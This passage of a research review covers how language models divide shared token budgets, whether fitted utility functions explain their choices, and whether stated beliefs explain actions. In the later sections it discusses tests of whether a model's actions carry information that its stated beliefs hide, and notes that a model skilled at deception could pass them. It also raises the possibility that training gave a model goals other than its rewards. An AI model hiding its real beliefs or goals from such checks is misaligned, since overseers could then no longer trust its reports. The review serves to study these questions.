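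Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, on mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each exam had a shared token budget for all its questions and listed each question's point value. The models could answer in any order. The table shows how the number of tokens spent on a question correlated with its position, difficulty and point value.

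| Correlation of tokens spent with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly started with the first question and left few or no tokens for later ones. In the longest exams, the five smaller open models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23%. In one set of ten-question exams, the models worked on the questions with the best return per token no more often than if they had chosen at random. They used about a third of their tokens on questions that the same model had failed even with up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone.

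The two DeepSeek-V4 models tended to start with the hardest questions when those came first, even though they were worth the least. They scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the same exams began with the easy questions. Telling models to plan helped them reach more questions, raising the share that the smaller models reached in the longest exams from 40% to 54%. Their effort was still only weakly related to the points available.

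Fan and colleagues also gave each question a separate prompt and an equal share of the budget. In five-question exams, this method scored 2.6 points lower on average than letting the models divide the budget, but in 20-question exams it scored 5.0 points higher. Some of that advantage may come from the separate prompts, which remove the distraction of the other questions.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, found a similar problem in stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, released in April and May 2026. The models took part in contests of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget for all six, set at either 20% or 80% of what the models used without a limit. In some contests they could only write, and in others they could also run code and see how much of the budget remained.

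The researchers also ran each model on every problem separately with different budgets, and used the results to work out which division of the contest budget should have scored highest. This division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. The table gives the average number of problems solved with the 80% budget, with the score for the best division in brackets.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Abstract reasoning |
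|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 2.52 (2.80) | 2.60 (3.12) | 1.58 (2.75) |
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 4.40 (5.32) | 4.80 (5.53) | 4.72 (5.24) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 4.18 (4.96) | 2.68 (3.48) | 2.52 (4.15) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with tools | 4.85 (5.02) | 4.52 (5.08) | 5.12 (5.34) |

Opus 4.8 with tools came fairly close to the best division, even though that is a very high standard. The best division is calculated from results that no model could know in advance. Because each problem had only five runs at each budget, the calculation also favours problems on which the model happened to be lucky.

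At the 80% budget without tools, an equal split also beat the models' own division for three or four of the six main models (the paper gives both counts). This comparison is less fair than Fan and colleagues' version because the equal split got credit for a problem if any of the separate runs had solved it within that problem's share of the budget. A model with a 30% chance of success on each run would succeed at least once in five runs 83% of the time.

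Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the gap. When two of the models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, their success rate was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than when they saw that problem alone. The models also adapted little during a contest. GPT-5.5 with tools never substantively changed its strategy in response to what it had learned.

Simple rules helped in some cases. When DeepSeek-V4 Pro had to take a first look at every programming problem before returning to any, its average score rose from 2.60 to 4.10. But the same rule lowered the abstract reasoning score of Tencent's Hy3 from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that a first look is more useful in programming because tests quickly show which problems deserve more work.

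*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that agents did better when given a separate step for deciding what to do next. This held for three frontier models on four benchmarks, in every comparison at the main budget settings. The agents also used more of their budget, so the gain didn't come only from using it better.

### Why models can adapt to difficulty and still ration badly

In Fan and colleagues' exams, models rationed tokens well in some ways and badly in others. They used more tokens on harder questions, particularly in short exams, but hardly adjusted for point values. Both results could occur if models take the questions in order and work on each until it seems finished. Harder questions take longer to finish, so on a single problem this looks like a sensible response to difficulty. But a model working this way doesn't compare what the next 1,000 tokens would achieve on the current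 question with what they would achieve on another. Hu and colleagues' puzzles couldn't reveal this failure to compare, because the models solved them one at a time with no shared budget.

Training may have produced the habit. Developers often reward reasoning models for correct answers to single problems, where tokens saved on one problem can't be used on another. If so, training with a penalty for each token used, or with a token budget shared across problems, should weaken the habit.

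### Training models to ration their thinking

De Sabbata and colleagues put a price on tokens. Their reward has the same form as the one that Oh and Gobet describe:

reward = ln(chance of the correct answer with the reasoning / chance without it) − γ × number of tokens

Here γ is the penalty for each token. The experiments used two small Llama 3 models from 2024. For each question, the model wrote four chains of thought, and the next round of training used the ones with above-average rewards. The 8-billion-parameter model then used 146 tokens of reasoning per question, compared with 215 under a standard method that rewards only correct answers, and its accuracy was about the same. The difference in reasoning length between easy and hard questions also grew, so the model hadn't simply learned to write less about everything.

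Because this reward uses a logarithm, it can differ from the value of computation. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% gives the same reward as raising it from 50% to 100%, although the first adds 0.01 to the expected score and the second adds 0.5. The penalty per token is also fixed, so it doesn't rise when other questions are waiting.

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B directly on shared budgets. The model received three problems at once and had to deal with them in order. Before each one, it either predicted whether the solution would take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more, or decided to skip the problem. It first learned from examples of good predictions and skips. It then trained with reinforcement learning, earning a point for each correct answer whose length it had predicted correctly.

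The table shows the average number of problems solved, out of three, when harder problems came early.

| Training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Rewards for correct answers only | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Rewards for correct answers and predictions | 1.12 | 0.93 |

With 512 tokens, the fully trained model beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 0.49. Most of the improvement came from training on correct answers alone. Learning to predict costs helped only with the smaller token budget, where it added another 0.25 to the score.

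The order of the problems also mattered less after training. With 512 tokens, the original model solved 0.55 problems on average when the easiest came first and 0.15 when harder ones came early. The fully trained model solved 1.08 and 0.93, respectively. It still outperformed the original with four or five problems, and with budgets of up to 4,096 tokens.

The same small model improved with training, which suggests that poor rationing is at least partly a learned habit rather than a fixed limit. But Zhao and colleagues fixed the order of the answers, so the model learned when to skip a problem without having to choose where to start or when to come back.

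## Is there a utility function behind the choices, and can a limit be told from a preference?

If choices are consistent enough, some utility function will reproduce them. Large language models have become more consistent in this sense, but a utility function that fits a model's choices needn't be what produces them. A preference, a limit and a learned bias can all lead to the same choice. Experiments can often tell them apart, but only with assumptions about how the model chooses.

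### Consistent choices

A revealed-preference test checks whether choices contradict each other, and it can be run without knowing what the chooser wants. Under the basic rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. In shopping tasks, "available" means affordable. Suppose a model has $12 to spend on tea and coffee. When tea costs $1 a packet and coffee $2, it buys 2 packets of tea and 5 of coffee. When the prices are swapped, it buys 5 of tea and 2 of coffee. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for $9. No utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits these two purchases.

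An early study of this kind was *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023), by Yiting Chen and colleagues. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of several studies that found models acting rationally in narrow tasks, such as a handful of budget decisions. Such results are weak evidence about a model's preferences. A model that spends its whole budget on tea at any price counts as rational, whether it prefers tea or just buys the first item on the list.

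### Utilities over 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know whether models have consistent preferences about the world in general. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and tested 23 models from 2023 and 2024. Each prompt asked which of two outcomes, A or B, the model would prefer. They usually repeated a prompt ten times and showed the outcomes in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program selected the pairs that would be most informative.

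They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If x's average is 1 higher than the other outcome's and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce. Larger models' choices also fitted a utility function better, and their utilities for lotteries came closer to the expected utility of the prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

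They also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates, and report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This figure comes from fitting a curve to the utility of different numbers of lives N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Because the curve is logarithmic, a small difference in utility can become a large exchange rate. If a were 0.2 for both countries, a utility gap of 0.46, on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3, would imply a tenfold difference in the value of a life. The curves fitted GPT-4o's utilities closely, so the rate needn't be random error. But if the wording modestly shifted one country's utilities, that would also appear as a large difference in the value of lives.

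### Does the utility function survive a change of wording?

To test this, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. This is good evidence of a stable overall ranking, but the test included outcomes as different as a $10 gift and an asteroid devastating the Earth. A model can rank such outcomes consistently and still reverse its choice between two similar ones when the wording changes. In the gambling experiments, for example, rewording moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalents by around a token.

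The utilities also depend on the character a model is playing. When Llama 3.3 70B answered as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. One network can therefore produce very different utility functions. The utilities a model shows when it isn't told to play a character may belong to the assistant character it learned in post-training, but they would still matter to anyone using the assistant.

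### Three reasons to pick option A

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows only "A" or "B". In support, they found that treating such answers as an even split made the fitted utilities better at predicting a model's other choices.

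A bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern. Suppose GPT-4o values the car at $3,400 but acts as if whichever option comes first were worth $600 more. With $3,000 listed first, it compares $3,600 with $3,400 and takes the money. With the car first, it compares $4,000 with $3,000 and takes the car. It answers "A" both times, although it values the car above $3,000. The bias is too small to change its choice when the money is $1,000 or $10,000.

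Raising the sum in small steps would help to separate the two explanations. With this bias, the model would start taking the money at about $2,800 when the money came first and at about $4,000 when the car came first. The midpoint, $3,400, is the value of the car, and half the gap, $600, is the size of the bias. By contrast, a chooser that finds the car exactly as good as $3,000 should prefer $3,500 to the car. A wide range of sums at which the model always answers "A" would therefore suggest a bias, or an inability to compare money with cars, rather than indifference. The published example includes only three sums.

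A model that always picks option A might also be miscalculating. The table shows how it should react to three changes under each explanation.

| Why the model picks A | Swap the order | Improve the other option | Allow more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers that option | Still picks the same option | Switches when the other becomes better for it | Little change |
| It favours whatever comes first | Picks the new first option | Switches when the improvement outweighs the bias | Bias may shrink |
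| It misjudges which option is better | Still picks the same option | Switches too early or too late | Switches closer to the right point |

Gemma 4's immediate answers in Foster's matching game fit the second row, because a larger prize could outweigh its tendency to pick the first-listed action.

Telling the first row from the third is harder, because the experimenter has to know where the model should switch. This is easy to work out if the prompt tells the model to win as much money as possible. Without such an instruction, a model that turns down a good gamble may be cautious or may have misjudged the odds. More reasoning doesn't always show which, because it can change a model's goal as well as correct its mistakes. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, thinking strengthened the effect of a prompt that told the model to act afraid.

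### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They were writing about inferring human preferences, but the argument applies to any agent. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions:

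behaviour = p(R)

An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects the two. Suppose a model always takes a sure $5 over a gamble worth $10 on average. The following accounts all fit:

- The model wants nothing, and its planner takes the sure amount regardless.
- The model wants to take sure amounts, and its planner is perfect.
- The model wants to avoid sure amounts, and its planner always does the opposite of what the model wants.

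More data can't rule out any of these accounts, because we can extend each one to fit whatever the model does in any other situation, including when we swap the options or change the payoffs.

Choosing the simplest account can't distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. A few extra lines turn any such program into a description of the agent's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. All three accounts above need only a few lines more than that shortest description, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the third account, adds hardly any length.

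Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person would be longer, because it has to specify each of the person's biases. They don't prove this part, and their results depend on using a reasonable programming language.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent probably wants or what counts as reasoning well. The tests in the table rely on two such assumptions: that the model doesn't care about the order of the options for its own sake, and that more reasoning usually brings its choices closer to its goals. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the data.

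Bounded optimality can also serve as such an assumption. If a model makes the best use of its limited means, an observer who knows its limits can try to infer its goals from its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann object that for people this would mean assuming that human goals roughly match evolution's, which they consider false. The equivalent for a language model would be to assume that its goals match its training rewards, which would rule out in advance that training had given it other goals.

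### An adviser that misreads the question

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) assume that an AI adviser has a stable ranking of the options and attribute any inconsistency to misreading. For example, a user might ask for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and receive one from a political science journal, because the adviser interprets "economics" too broadly. In their model, the adviser reads a menu S as another set, I(S), and recommends the option it ranks highest in that set. If menu T includes everything in S, then I(T) must include everything in I(S).

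This restriction lets an observer learn about the adviser's ranking without knowing how the adviser misreads questions. Suppose the adviser recommends Roma when asked for an Italian restaurant in a street, and Sakura when asked for any restaurant there. However it understood the first question, its options included Roma, so its options for the wider question did too. It must therefore rank Sakura above Roma. If it also recommended Sakura among a town's Japanese restaurants and Roma among all the town's restaurants, it would have to rank Roma above Sakura as well, so no single ranking would fit. Kops and Tsakas prove that recommendations fit their model if and only if they contain no cycle of this sort.

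Recommendations that pass may still reveal only part of the ranking. To recover all of it, Kops and Tsakas assume the adviser never confuses two menus, so its only possible mistake is to swap the options' identities. In their example, the adviser ranks x above y and y above z, but reads x as y, y as z, and z as x.

| Menu | What the adviser reads | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| x | y | y |
| y | z | z |
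| z | x | x |
| x, y | y, z | y |
| y, z | x, z | x |
| x, z | x, y | x |
| x, y, z | x, y, z | x |

Four of the seven recommendations aren't on the menu. The adviser also breaks the weak axiom, since it picks y from a menu of x and y but x from a menu of all three, even though its ranking never changes. We can learn how it misreads each option from the menus with one option, then use the other recommendations to work out the full ranking. So in this case we can tell a limit from a preference.

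The result changes if the adviser always recommends an option from the menu but may overlook any of the options. Every pattern of recommendations then fits every ranking, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A language model might notice an option in a list of three and miss it in a list of fifty, which would break the rule that a larger menu is never read more narrowly. The theory also assumes a fixed recommendation for each menu, but a language model may misread the same question differently each time. Kops and Tsakas report no experiments, so it is unknown how often real models meet their conditions.

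### Random and systematic errors

Repeating a question shows which errors are random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to ask whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They divide a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always says 12, and another says 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

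The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 answers per question. In science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety, incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But even among answers to the same question, the longer half was more incoherent than the shorter half, with little difference in accuracy. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long answer may therefore be a sign of incoherence rather than its cause.

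Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Their data support this only for tasks like those they tested, where they saw no serious conflict between the training rewards and the right answers. They warn that systematic errors could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. Incoherence can also rise while a model becomes more predictable. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, incoherence rises from 40% to 75%. Random behaviour isn't always a failure, since the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors requires it.

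The finding can be reconciled with Mazeika and colleagues' claim that preferences become more coherent with scale, because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked for single-letter answers and combined about ten for each prompt, which removes much of the random variation. Hägele and colleagues found the same effect in o4-mini, whose variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they averaged. A large model can therefore have a stable average ranking of outcomes and still act erratically in a long task. Repeating a prompt doesn't reveal what causes the systematic part of a model's behaviour, which could be a learned bias, a consistent misreading or a different goal.

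### How closely do choices follow expected utility?

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes measuring how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, instead of classifying the agent as rational or irrational. The measure, α, is the rationality parameter λ from quantal response, and a higher value means the choices follow expected utility more closely. Utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If one option's expected utility is 0.05 higher than another's, the agent picks it 73% of the time at α = 20 and 99% at α = 100.

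The agent's beliefs and utilities are much harder to estimate than α. A 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.6 and a 60% chance of one worth 0.5 have the same expected utility, so choices alone may not show which combination of belief and utility the agent holds. Adding gambles with stated odds should in principle solve this, because the experimenter then knows the probabilities. But in Helzner's simulations, replacing some of the choices with such gambles narrowed the estimates of utility by less than 1%.

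Helzner tried the measure on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had to prioritise insurance claims and choose between bets on urns. A higher sampling temperature should lower α. GPT-4o's α fell in both tasks, and in the urn task it went from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. Claude showed no clear trend in either task, but temperature may still have affected it. The insurance test for Claude could reliably detect only falls of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's fall in that task was about 25.

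A model can have a high α without having sensible beliefs. Each analysis covered 30 items, each described by 32 numbers, so the fitted beliefs could take almost any pattern across the items. In this application, α may reflect how consistently a model follows some ranking more than whether it reasons well about probabilities. Helzner warns against using α to rank models by rationality.

### Do stated beliefs explain actions?

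If choices can't separate beliefs from utilities, an experimenter can ask the model for its beliefs. Suppose a medical model doesn't diagnose a disease. It may assign the disease a low probability, or it may assign a fairly high one but give a false alarm a low utility. The experimenter could tell which from the probability the model states, as long as that number reflects the belief behind its decision.

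Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed two tests of this that don't require knowing the model's utilities. They consider a broad class of near-rational agents, which choose the probability q(a) of each action to maximise

sum of q(a) × expected utility of a − C(q)

C is a penalty that depends only on the probabilities of the actions and makes the agent spread its choices or stay near a default. One version of C gives quantal response, and another gives Ortega and Braun's agent, which is penalised for departing from its default. Utility can depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the rest of the patient's description. Any behaviour would fit without this restriction, so the restriction works as a normative assumption.

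The first test is whether a model's actions carry information that its stated beliefs leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, then diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 have the disease and only 10 of the others do, the model fails the test, because its diagnoses help predict who is ill among patients to whom it gave the same probability. It fails even though 30% was accurate for the group as a whole. A model with inaccurate beliefs can pass if its actions reveal no more about who is ill than its stated probabilities do.

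The second test is whether actions change with beliefs. As the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. The models in the experiment could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and looked for a way to score the three actions so that the average score would rise from each group to the next.

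The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, which the models saw five times. They asked for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations so that one answer couldn't influence the other.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how much information the stated beliefs left out, the researchers predicted who was ill from the belief alone and from the belief and action together. Adding the action reduced the average squared error by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama. The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, so many of the failures may be too small to matter. Some may also result from rounding or random variation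 in the stated numbers. If a model outputs "30%" for two patients but acts on estimates of 27% and 33%, its actions will carry extra information even though nothing is being hidden.

The models did better on the second test. Actions clearly changed with beliefs in nine combinations, and the results in six more were compatible with this. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. Passing both tests would show that a model behaves like some near-rational agent with the stated beliefs, but Yamin and colleagues note that a model skilled at deception could also pass.

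### Irrationality or misaligned values?

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, claim to separate a model's failure to pursue its values from a failure to have the right ones. Their measure, "rational value risk", is

average utility of ideal answers − average utility of the model's answers

The ideal is the best that any setting of the model's parameters could achieve, which is a much higher standard than the best use of the parameters it has. On tasks with checkable answers, Qian and He give a right answer a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, and assume the ideal is always right, so the measure equals the error rate. GPT-5.5's risk of 0.431 on recent mathematics competitions means it got about 43% of its answers wrong. A model that used its abilities perfectly but couldn't solve those problems would get the same score.

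The utilities also come from the answer key rather than from the model's own values, so the measure can't show whether a wrong answer came from poor reasoning or a different aim. Qian and He found that Tülu 3 8B's risk on a mathematics benchmark fell from 0.724 to 0.342 over successive post-training stages. This drop shows only that the model became more accurate, though they conclude that aligning a model's values reduces its irrationality without removing it.

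Conversation has no answer key, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers served as the ideal. A judge compared these answers, and those of the model under test, with answers that people had preferred, scoring a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. When Llama 3.1 8B was its own judge on one benchmark, it gave DeepSeek's answers an average of 0.643 and its own 0.524. This test is closer to the original claim because it uses the model's own judgement, but it may only show that Llama can recognise better answers than it can write. The scores also depend on the judge. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers 0.972 and the supposed ideal 0.970, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model from the same family as the ideal, gave Qwen's answers 0.824 and the ideal 0.904.

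Qian and He's other experiments provide better evidence that models waste ability, because they compare a model with itself. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each problem in the mathematics benchmark several times and submitted the most common answer, its error rate fell from 45% with two attempts to 21% with 32. Temperature mattered too, although Qian and He describe its effect as small. With single answers, Llama got 34% wrong at a temperature of 0 and 53% wrong at 1. Its parameters were the same throughout, so its worse results were partly due to how the researchers ran it. Lowering the temperature requires no extra tokens, but making 32 attempts uses about 16 times as many as making two, so two could still be the best choice on a limited budget.
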